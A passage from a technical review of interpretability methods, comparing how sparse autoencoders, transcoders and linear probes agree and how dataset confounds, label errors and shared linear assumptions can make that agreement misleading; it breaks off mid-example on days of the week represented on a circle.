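One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues studied was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent in Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. All the classifiers used the activation at the last token, so the researchers checked how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. The researchers then ran the logistic probe for the same task on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

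The success of both methods does not by itself show that Gemma represents AI authorship. A yes-or-no detector that fires on a share h of the positive examples and a share f of the negative ones has an AUROC of (1 + h − f)/2. A detector of final full stops would therefore reach 0.82 without any information about who wrote the texts if AI texts ended in a full stop 64 percentage points more often than human texts did.

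Other datasets of human and AI text have similar flaws. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes three sets drawn from scientific preprints. A classifier that used only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes separated the human and AI texts with an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.997. Two collections of abstracts had almost no such formatting differences, but word frequencies still separated the classes nearly perfectly, mainly because the average word length differed. The paper treats formatting as an accident of how people collected the documents and style as a legitimate signal, but a latent and a probe could agree equally well on either.

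Smith and colleagues removed misleading differences of this kind from their data on harmful requests. The harmless training requests came from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, because the harmful examples were all instructions. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether requests ended in brackets.

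They add that an SAE for one network can help to find flaws in data meant for another, because the flaws belong to the data. For the same reason, a probe can do well on an untrained network. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Pythia-1B before and after the network was trained. On the benchmark's classification tasks, the probes were 94% accurate with the trained network and 84% accurate with the untrained one, whose weights were still random. Much of the information the probes needed was evidently in the text, and even random weights preserved it.

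### When both methods contradict the labels

CoLA is a set of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with about a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, including "He will can go". A logistic probe trained on the CoLA labels also classified some sentences as ungrammatical against their labels, including "In front of them happen". "An example of these substances be tobacco" was among the five strongest such cases for both the latent and the probe.

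Shared labels cannot easily explain this agreement, because both detectors contradicted the labels. The agreement could still come from shared activations. If Gemma's activations only indicated that a sentence was unusual, the latent and the probe might both respond to that, and the labels could still be right.

The researchers asked three other language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from the CoLA label for 25% of these sentences, and for all the sentences that the researchers list as the strongest cases. It used neither Gemma's activations nor a classifier trained on CoLA, so it could have matched the labels. This outside check made the agreement informative. In the punctuation case, the outside check was to look at how the texts ended.

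The vote also has weaknesses. One of the listed sentences, "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did," is good English, if a little literary. Language models trained on similar text may all be biased against rare constructions, and Gemma may share that bias. In a similar check of CoLA with native speakers, the disagreement rate was only 13%. The true error rate may therefore be well below 25%, though "He will can go" is hard to defend as grammatical.

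Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the classifiers against the vote. The latent, a probe on 128 latents and the logistic probe were all about as accurate as the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the latent did best and the logistic probe worst. This sounds like a success for the SAE, but a classifier that reproduced every label would score zero on those sentences and a coin toss would score 50%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the labels themselves are 75% accurate. A classifier with the same overall accuracy that gets 60% of the mislabelled sentences right must get 20% of the others wrong:

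0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75

The result shows that the latent matched the faulty labels less closely. This is expected because a classifier fitted to one latent has little capacity to learn the labels' mistakes.

### How labels reach an unsupervised method

Researchers often use the probe's labels to choose the latent, so a match between the two can look more independent than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues in some experiments, chose latents by the difference in average activity between the classes. For a latent that was active on every text, so that the ReLU never set it to zero, this difference would be

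mean(zᵢ with the concept) − mean(zᵢ without it) = eᵢ · w

where w is the difference in means of the activations. Ranking such latents is the same as ranking their encoder vectors by their dot product with w. If researchers then compared the winner with a difference-in-means probe, the selection itself would have favoured a match. Real latents are inactive on most texts, so the relation is looser. Still, a flaw in the labelled texts affects both methods, because whatever separates the classes shapes w and also decides which latent wins.

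Some tests of SAE quality go further and use a probe as the standard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced one called targeted probe perturbation. They train a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and give each latent a score for each probe:

(dᵢ · w) × (mean(zᵢ with the concept) − mean(zᵢ without it))

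Here w is the probe's weight vector. The evaluation sets the highest-scoring latents to zero and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. In a good SAE, removing the latents chosen for one probe should lower that probe's accuracy without affecting the others.

Damage to the intended probe is weak evidence that the removed latents represent the concept. Apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, the average gap between the probe's scores for positive and negative texts is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, so removing the latents with the largest contributions has to shrink it. The effect on the other probes is more informative, because the selection does not guarantee it. The test does not involve the network's output, so it shows how the SAE relates to the probes but not whether the network uses either. In SAEBench, SAEs for the untrained Pythia-1B scored higher on this test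 than SAEs for the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the probes for the untrained network were less accurate before any latents were removed.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked several such tests on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When the ten highest-scoring latents were removed, an SAE's result on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well its decoder vectors matched the true features. Sparse probing, which also chooses latents by labels but scores them on new examples, had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that involved features the SAE could be expected to learn. Using labels therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a test, but the labels in this experiment came straight from the true features, so they couldn't have the kind of flaw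 that affected the AI-text dataset. Sparse probes with 16 latents also scored above 99% on single features for almost every SAE, although the average cosine between decoder vectors and true features was only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore detect a feature almost perfectly even when the SAE's decoder vectors match the true directions rather poorly.

The first-letter test is a better example of how to use a probe. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect the letter a token starts with, then found the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to each probe. The latent for S did not fire on the word "short", although the probe classified the word correctly. A latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe. This is called absorption, and it lets the SAE use one active latent instead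 of two.

Until this point, the probe was the only evidence that anything was missing. Chanin and colleagues then removed the "short" latent while the network was spelling the word, and the network's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This confirmed from the network's answers that the probe's direction mattered. The labels were also unusually reliable, because the first letter of a word is a matter of fact.

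This check stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. SAEBench replaces it with a measure that works at every layer. The new measure treats the probes as "ground truths" and counts a latent as absorbing if its decoder vector contributes to the probe's direction where the main latents contribute too little. But a probe's weights can include directions that only cancel noise, like the second coordinate of the probe (1, −0.9) in the earlier example. A latent with the decoder vector (0, −1) would have a cosine of 0.67 with that probe, so the measure could count it as absorbing even though it has absorbed nothing.

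Labels can also come from the SAE. The AxBench concepts were descriptions of latents, so the benchmark leaves out any concept for which the SAE had no latent, and agreement on its list may overstate agreement on concepts in general. Differences in writing style could also help probes, label-selected latents and the word-count baseline alike, because Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the positive training examples but took the negative ones from the Gemma model under study. The test data limit this advantage because they also include hard negatives written by GPT-4o mini. A detector of GPT-4o mini's style would fail on those, though it could still succeed on the negatives from Gemma.

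### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's success reveals something about the activations or only shows that the probe learned the task from its training examples. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

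A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

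If the labelled texts contain a confound, a probe can have high selectivity even if the network doesn't encode the property, because random labels break the link with the confound as well. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. For example, a probe that detected final full stops would do well on the real AI-text labels and badly on random ones. Control tasks can expose a probe that would fit any labels, but they can't expose reliance on a confound. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained deliberately on features that accompany a concept without being necessary to it, and found that the ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

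Later work also questioned what the control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, changing the network should have made little difference. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

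*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to penalising probes for memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. It also argues that a perfect probe would teach us about the language instead of the network. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations, which must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The usual reply is that linear probes test whether information is easy to extract, which does depend on the network. The paper accepts that this is a reasonable aim but says nobody had defined "easy" properly.

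An alternative to a control task is to measure how much information the activations add to a simpler source. For English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A word vector that ignored context reduced it to 0.39 bits, and activations from the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23. Most of what a probe on BERT could predict was therefore available from the word alone.

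Researchers have since adapted control tasks to specific confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with position in the text, so a probe might only be detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

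The same design would have revealed the full-stop confound. If researchers shuffled the human and AI labels among texts with the same last token, a control probe could still learn that full stops suggest AI, and a real probe that relied only on full stops would do no better. However, researchers have to suspect the confound before they can build this control.

### Separating the evidence

Some precautions work even against confounds that nobody has thought of. One is to choose the latent before looking at the labels, for example from its description and the texts that activate it most. The full-stop latent had the description "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so nobody would have chosen it as a detector of AI authorship. But descriptions are often poor, so this method misses many real matches. A compromise is to choose the latent using one labelled dataset and test it unchanged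 on data from another source.

The probe should also be tested on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes for unsafe requests on 450 prompts from one dataset and tests them on 2,474 prompts from others. Such a test helps only if the new data don't share the flaw in the training data. Part of that test set comes from Alpaca, whose questions caused the problem at DeepMind, so anyone who pairs Alpaca with harmful instructions should check again whether question marks distinguish the two.

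The same paper trains classifiers on the text alone, using words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters or just the length of the prompt, and takes the best as its baseline. Trying several kinds matters because a classifier that counts words may ignore spaces and punctuation, and so miss the flaw in the AI-text data. The baseline also needs enough labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies detected toxic messages with an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples, but only 0.836 with 500, of which about 38 were toxic. A weak baseline can make it seem that detecting a concept requires the network's activations when the text is enough.

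If the text-only baseline does as well as the latent and the probe, the latter two may still be detecting the concept, but this dataset can't be used to tell. The researchers then need texts on which the baseline fails. For sentiment, these could be phrases such as "not bad", where counting words gives the wrong answer. A latent and a probe that relied on the same words as the baseline would fail on these texts too, so if both succeed, reliance on those words doesn't explain their agreement.

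## Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Flawed labels cannot explain a match between an SAE latent and a transcoder latent if researchers chose both without using labels. However, both tools still assume linearity and sparsity, and they are often trained on the same text. A transcoder's independence as a check on an SAE therefore depends on which errors it can expose by predicting the MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation.

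### What the change of target can expose

Suppose an SAE trained on an MLP's input has a latent for text from online forums. Representing information that the MLP ignores does little to help a transcoder predict the MLP's output, so a similar latent in the transcoder would be evidence that the MLP responds to forum text, or at least to something that usually comes with it, such as informal spelling. The absence of such a latent would not show that the SAE was wrong, because the MLP may ignore information that is present in its input.

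An SAE trained on the MLP's output can go wrong in a different way. Let x be how far the temperature in a weather report is above normal. Suppose one neuron fires when x is positive and another when x is negative, and both write the same vector v, which stands for extreme weather. The output is

ReLU(x) v + ReLU(−x) v = |x| v

The SAE receives only multiples of v, so a single latent can reconstruct them perfectly, and its training data doesn't show that the MLP processes heat and cold separately. A transcoder latent fires on only one side of a flat boundary, so the transcoder needs two latents. Someone who assumed that the SAE's latent corresponded to one unit of the MLP's computation would be wrong, and the transcoder could reveal the mistake.

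Neither argument guarantees that transcoder latents correspond to parts of the MLP. Training rewards any set of latents that predicts the output well, even if the MLP computes the output differently. The loss also counts errors in every part of the output, so a transcoder has to model even the parts that later layers don't use.

### Studies that rank the two methods

Most comparisons of transcoders and sparse autoencoders measure which performs better. This doesn't show whether they find the same features. For example, two dictionaries that each have 80 interpretable latents out of 100 could share all 80 or none.

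Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random latents from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on MLP inputs at the same layer, without knowing which tool each latent came from. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly and found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. With samples this small, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

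The SAE and transcoder differed more in the kinds of pattern their latents responded to. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. A possible explanation is that the activation prominently represents the current token, but the MLP at this layer does little with that information alone. The ratings are not enough to confirm this, and Dunefsky and colleagues left a comparison of the two sets of features to later work.

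In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) automated the rating of latents. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 texts that activate it, then used the explanation to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. In Pythia-160M, the average score was 70.2% for SAE latents, 78.7% for transcoder latents and 80.9% for the latents of skip transcoders, which have a direct linear path from input to output. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents scored 75.8% and skip transcoder latents 79.6%.

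The ordinary transcoder's features had better explanations than the SAE's, but it approximated the MLP slightly less well. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the MLP's output in Pythia-160M with each tool's output, the model's loss rose by 1.23% with the ordinary transcoder, 1.10% with the SAE and 0.73% with the skip transcoder. On sparse probing, skip transcoders and SAEs did about equally well, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers.

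The two tools also had similar rates of absorption, though the measurements were noisy. This is more relevant to agreement than the rankings are, because if a latent for "short" had absorbed part of the general latent for S in both dictionaries, comparing them would not reveal the error. Absorption may affect different words in each, but the similar rates give no reason to expect a transcoder to correct an SAE's absorption errors.

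*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) also ranks transcoders against SAEs, training both on MLPs in FLUX.1, a model that generates an image from a text prompt over several steps. It compares them at three depths in both the text-processing and image-processing parts of the network. With equal numbers of active latents, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs as accurately as the SAEs or slightly more accurately in all six settings. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) also treats the two tools as competitors, using both as baselines for a method that links features in adjacent layers.

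Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the connections between a transcoder's latents contain useful information that can't be found from which latents fire together. FLUX.1 tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. On eight prompts of this kind, it produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images, and suppressing a latent for red raised the figure to 56.2%. Suppressing three more latents chosen from the transcoder's connections raised it to 82.1%. When the researchers instead chose three latents that often fire together with the one for red, which they could also have done with an SAE, the figure was 76.7%.

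That difference was not statistically significant, but the first choice destroyed the pictured object in fewer images (13.8% compared with 21.7%). The connections seem to have helped the researchers avoid latents that the object depended on. But all the latents came from transcoders, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing them and does not test an SAE.

### A network with known units

In an ordinary network, nobody has a list of the true features against which to check the two tools. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model that supplies one. It has five layers, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active for each token:

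MLP(m) = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, summed over the 8 neurons with the largest aᵢ, where aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · m)

Neuron i reads the input with the vector kᵢ and writes the vector vᵢ. Because so few neurons can be active at once, each has to specialise. For example, one fires when a character in a story learns a lesson, and another fires on loud noises. When a language model used descriptions of 100 random neurons to predict when they would fire, it was right 86.6% of the time. The figure was 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well, and guessing would give 50%.

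Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP in the middle layer. The SAE rebuilt the MLP's output from that output, and the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active at a time, exactly like the MLP. For each true neuron, the researchers found the latent with the most similar decoder vector dⱼ, then averaged the cosines:

score = (1/8192) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

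The transcoder scored 0.709 against the neurons' writing vectors and the SAE scored 0.465. The SAE's encoder vectors scored lower still, at 0.410, against the same writing vectors. The transcoder's encoder vectors had an average best cosine of 0.564 with the neurons' reading vectors. The transcoder also reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, with a normalised error of 0.010 compared with the SAE's 0.038.

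The SAE's poor score is surprising, because the test seems designed for it. Every output is a sum of at most 8 vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, so the SAE could have matched every writing vector perfectly by learning that list as its decoder vectors. It also receives the output it has to rebuild, while the transcoder has to work out both what each neuron reads and what it writes. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that help reconstruction but play no part in the computation. The transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to every input, which rules out many of these directions.

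The averages do not show how many neurons each tool recovered. This network's activations have 256 dimensions, and in a space that size the best of 8,192 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.23 with a given neuron's vector. If every neuron had either a perfect match or one no better than this, the transcoder would have recovered about 62% of the neurons and the SAE about 30%. The real matches are probably less clear-cut. But by this estimate the SAE would miss most neurons, so its failure to find one would be weak evidence that the neuron is absent. When an SAE and a transcoder disagree about how an MLP like this one produces its output, the transcoder's result deserves more weight.

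Korznikov and colleagues compared each tool with the true neurons but not with the other tool, so the scores also don't measure how well the two agree. If a neuron's best matches have the average cosines, 0.709 and 0.465, the cosine between those two latents could be anything from −0.29 to 0.95. It would be about 0.33 if the latents deviated from the neuron's vector in unrelated directions. A value near 0.95 would mean that they deviated in the same direction, and so agreed much better with each other than with the neuron. Matching the two tools' latents directly would show how often this happens.

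Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, using three seeds each time. The transcoder always scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE. In the main test, the transcoder has the same form as the MLP it approximates, which could give it an unfair advantage. The variations remove this exact match, but the transcoder and the MLP are both still single layers of sparsely active units.

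An ordinary MLP may have no small set of active units to recover. The sparse network is also tiny, its stories are simple, and the test covers SAEs trained on MLP outputs in one layer. The result therefore does not show that transcoders are better than SAEs on the residual stream, or that their advantage would be as large in a commercial model.

In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in this dense copy drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. Researchers could run a harder test by training an SAE and a transcoder on the copy, which doesn't have sparsity built in, while still using the original neurons for reference.

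### Latents that copy neurons

In larger language models, researchers can compare latents with the network's own neurons, though these may not be its true features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the latents were close copies of single neurons.

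The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that each neuron reads its input with two vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · m) × (uᵢ · m)

Here σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one reading along the sum of the two vectors and the other along their difference. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors have high cosine similarity with the reading and writing vectors, respectively, of the same unit. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

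With the threshold at 0.6, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of latent firings two thirds of the way through each network. With the threshold at 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, the range was 14% to 59%. The share depends on the definition and the transcoder, but it is usually large. Neuron features fire more often than other latents, so their share of the dictionary is much smaller than their share of firings. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the latents and 63.8% of the firings.

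A latent's encoder and decoder vectors both need to match a neuron's for the neuron's activity to reliably predict when the latent fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a neuron's. When the encoder cosine similarity was also above 0.85, the neuron's activity predicted the latent's firing almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.998. When the encoder cosine similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5, the median was only about 0.61.

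They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the random seed, because SAEs trained this way often learn different latents. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to it in both the encoder and decoder vectors. With a dictionary of 32,000 latents, 9,800 recurred, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 neuron features. The dictionary was about thirty times as large but had little more than twice as many recurring latents.

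Those transcoders used TopK. Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary that only neuron features recur across seeds does not hold for their JumpReLU transcoders. In one with 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without copying a neuron. The paper does not explain these. They could be features that the MLP spreads over several neurons, or they could reflect the training text or the design, which were the same in both runs.

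### Matching the output without matching the computation

The strongest evidence against the other latents comes from a comparison of how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes. For a small change δ in the MLP's input, the output changes by approximately Jδ, where the matrix J is the Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents:

J = Σᵢ dᵢ eᵢᵀ

Each transcoder latent reads from the MLP's input with its encoder vector and writes to the output with its decoder vector. Comparing how the transcoder and the MLP respond to input changes tests more than the training loss does, because a transcoder can predict the MLP's outputs well and still respond differently when its input changes. Similarly, a staircase with very small steps stays close to a ramp of the same height, but it is flat almost everywhere while the ramp slopes.

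Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the two Jacobians into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity. For a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, it was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave the same value, and using only the other latents gave about 0.05. The full transcoder was a poor match, although keeping an equal number of the most active neurons scored only 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. The test covers only small changes to the input, so the other latents could still matter for larger ones.

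Training a transcoder to predict well also does not determine which latents it learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors near the neurons' reading vectors, 92% of the latents ended with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% when they used random starting values. Both runs reached the same loss, so loss alone is not a reason to prefer either dictionary.

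They also replaced each MLP with its most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the neurons reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without helping to reproduce the model's behaviour. A transcoder avoids structure that the MLP doesn't use, but this result is evidence that some of its latents represent structure that later layers don't use.

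The important latents in a dictionary can be copies of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that copy these neurons, and removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The earlier work, the latents and the drop in accuracy all support the conclusion that the model uses these neurons for addition.

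However, transcoders sometimes separate concepts that individual neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and none was specific to the colour. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded more specifically to "red". This is only one prompt, but transcoders were meant to produce this kind of result, and a comparison limited to single neurons would miss it.

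### Detecting a phrase without representing it

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for concepts that transcoders have and neurons lack. They used 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, a classifier had to distinguish texts that contain it from texts with only one of its words in the relevant position. In their detailed results for Gemma 3 4B, single neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and groups of eight reached 0.98 to 0.99. They write that neurons have a mean AUROC of 0.988, but in the detailed results that figure is for single transcoder latents in the first layer.

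In either case, neurons can detect the phrases surprisingly well. To test whether the neurons represent the phrases specifically, the researchers took the best single neuron and the best single latent for each phrase and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the latents and in none for the neurons.

The two results are compatible because AUROC only compares the texts in the test. A neuron may respond more to "social security" than to "social" or "security" alone, and still respond much more strongly to something unrelated. An SAE latent and a transcoder latent could therefore agree on every test text even if neither was specific to the phrase. Checking what activates each latent most strongly across ordinary text would reveal this.

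The transcoders' success also depended on their training method. In Qwen 3 4B, a TopK transcoder's best latents had the phrase in their top text in only 2.6% of cases. A version that also trained smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own reached 21.7%, with a similar AUROC. Neurons do not always do poorly either. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides its MLPs into many small expert networks, the neurons in those experts matched 20.1% of the phrases.

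Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents phrases such as "social security" as separate features. Training rewards both transcoders and SAEs for using a latent on a common phrase that occurs in few texts, because one active latent can account for everything that regularly happens there. Finding a latent for such a phrase in both dictionaries would therefore be good evidence that the phrase has a consistent effect on the activations, but weaker evidence that the network treats it as a single unit.

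### Both methods on one layer

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in an appendix to the same paper. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs with different seeds on the MLP outputs in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using the same dictionary size and number of active latents as one of their pairs of transcoders for that layer. The encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE trained on outputs are in the same space, so they compared both with the neurons' output weights. The transcoder percentages in the table come from the counts in the paper.

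| | Transcoder | SAE of MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine needed to count as a neuron feature | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neuron features, share of the dictionary | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Neuron features, share of firings | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Neuron features that recur with another seed | 89% | 83% |
| Other latents that recur with another seed | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Recurring latents that are neuron features | 62% | 76% |

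The two columns look similar, but the SAE had a looser threshold and would have fewer neuron features under the transcoder's stricter one. Neither method requires information about neurons, yet both reliably find some of them. The transcoder's advantage in the Sparse Transformer may therefore be smaller in ordinary networks, but we can't tell how much smaller because the thresholds differ.

Shabalin and Piotrowski did not match the SAE's latents with the transcoder's, but their counts give a rough minimum for the overlap. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units counting each sign separately. The transcoder has about 14,200 neuron features and the SAE about 11,500. If no unit had two copies in the same dictionary, at least 5,200 units would have a copy in both. Some units have more than one copy, so the true minimum is lower, but the two dictionaries very probably overlap in this layer.

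When an SAE and a transcoder both have a latent that copies the same MLP neuron, a researcher can check the match against the MLP's weights. The neuron is certainly part of the network, but it may not represent a single concept. In one test, a language model had to decide which of two units a text belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the texts were those that activate the units most strongly, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts covered the whole range of activity. The SAE and transcoder latents could therefore share the neuron's mixture of meanings, and a researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this in both.

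A match between latents that do not copy neurons would be more surprising. Only 1.2% of these latents in the SAE reappeared when the seed changed, so a latent that arose by accident in one training run would be unlikely to appear again in a transcoder with a different target. Such a match would be good evidence of a regularity in what the MLP computes on the training text. However, both tools favour few active units, which could explain why they divided this regularity into latents in the same way.

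## The shared assumption that concepts are directions

SAEs, transcoders and linear probes all assume that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If this hypothesis is false for some concept, the three methods can all be wrong about that concept in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

### Reading, writing and steering

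*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of that term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims that people call the linear representation hypothesis.

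- **Reading:** a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. Lee and colleagues make this exact by fixing a network, a location in it, a concept and a distribution of texts. The concept is linearly readable there if some w and b keep the average error of w · h + b within a chosen tolerance.
- **Writing:** the activation is a sum of directions, h = Σ βᵢ dᵢ, where βᵢ is the strength of concept i. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a strict version for yes-or-no concepts. Switching a concept on while all others stay fixed must always change the vector by a positive multiple of the same unit vector.
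- **Steering:** adding dᵢ to the activation changes the network's output as the presence of the concept would.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* also describes a family of hypotheses, but distinguishes them by which representations they treat as the same. A concept can satisfy one of the three claims but not another. In the earlier example of three features packed into a plane, the network writes each feature as a direction, but nobody can read any of them when all three are present and their vectors cancel. In Boltz-1, a probe could read strands from the activations, but adding the probe's direction did not produce more strands.

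*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that reading features linearly requires more dimensions than writing them. If at most k of a network's m features are present at once, reading them all with linear functions requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². Classical methods that recover the features nonlinearly need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

A linear probe assumes only the reading claim, for one concept, and its failure is evidence against that claim. An SAE assumes the writing claim for the whole activation, and also that a linear function with a threshold can read each latent's strength. A large reconstruction error might mean that these assumptions are wrong or that the dictionary is too small. A transcoder assumes that it can read the MLP's input along directions and write the output as a sum of directions, and a large prediction error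 is just as ambiguous. None of the three methods tests the steering claim unless researchers add the vector to the activations and measure the effect.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The weak version also gives no reason to expect any particular concept to be a direction, so researchers have to test this for each concept, network and layer.

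### Seven days on a circle

In a simple case, all three methods can agree perfectly and still miss how a network represents something. Suppose that a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1:

xₖ = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), for k = 0 to 6

A linear probe for Monday can use Monday's point as its weight vector. Its score is 1 on Monday, 0.623 on Sunday and Tuesday, and negative on the other four days. Any threshold between 0.623 and 1 therefore separates Monday from the other six days, and the same method works for each of them.

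An SAE can use seven latents with a threshold of 0.8 and decoder vectors of length 5:

zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ · h − 0.8), dᵢ = 5xᵢ

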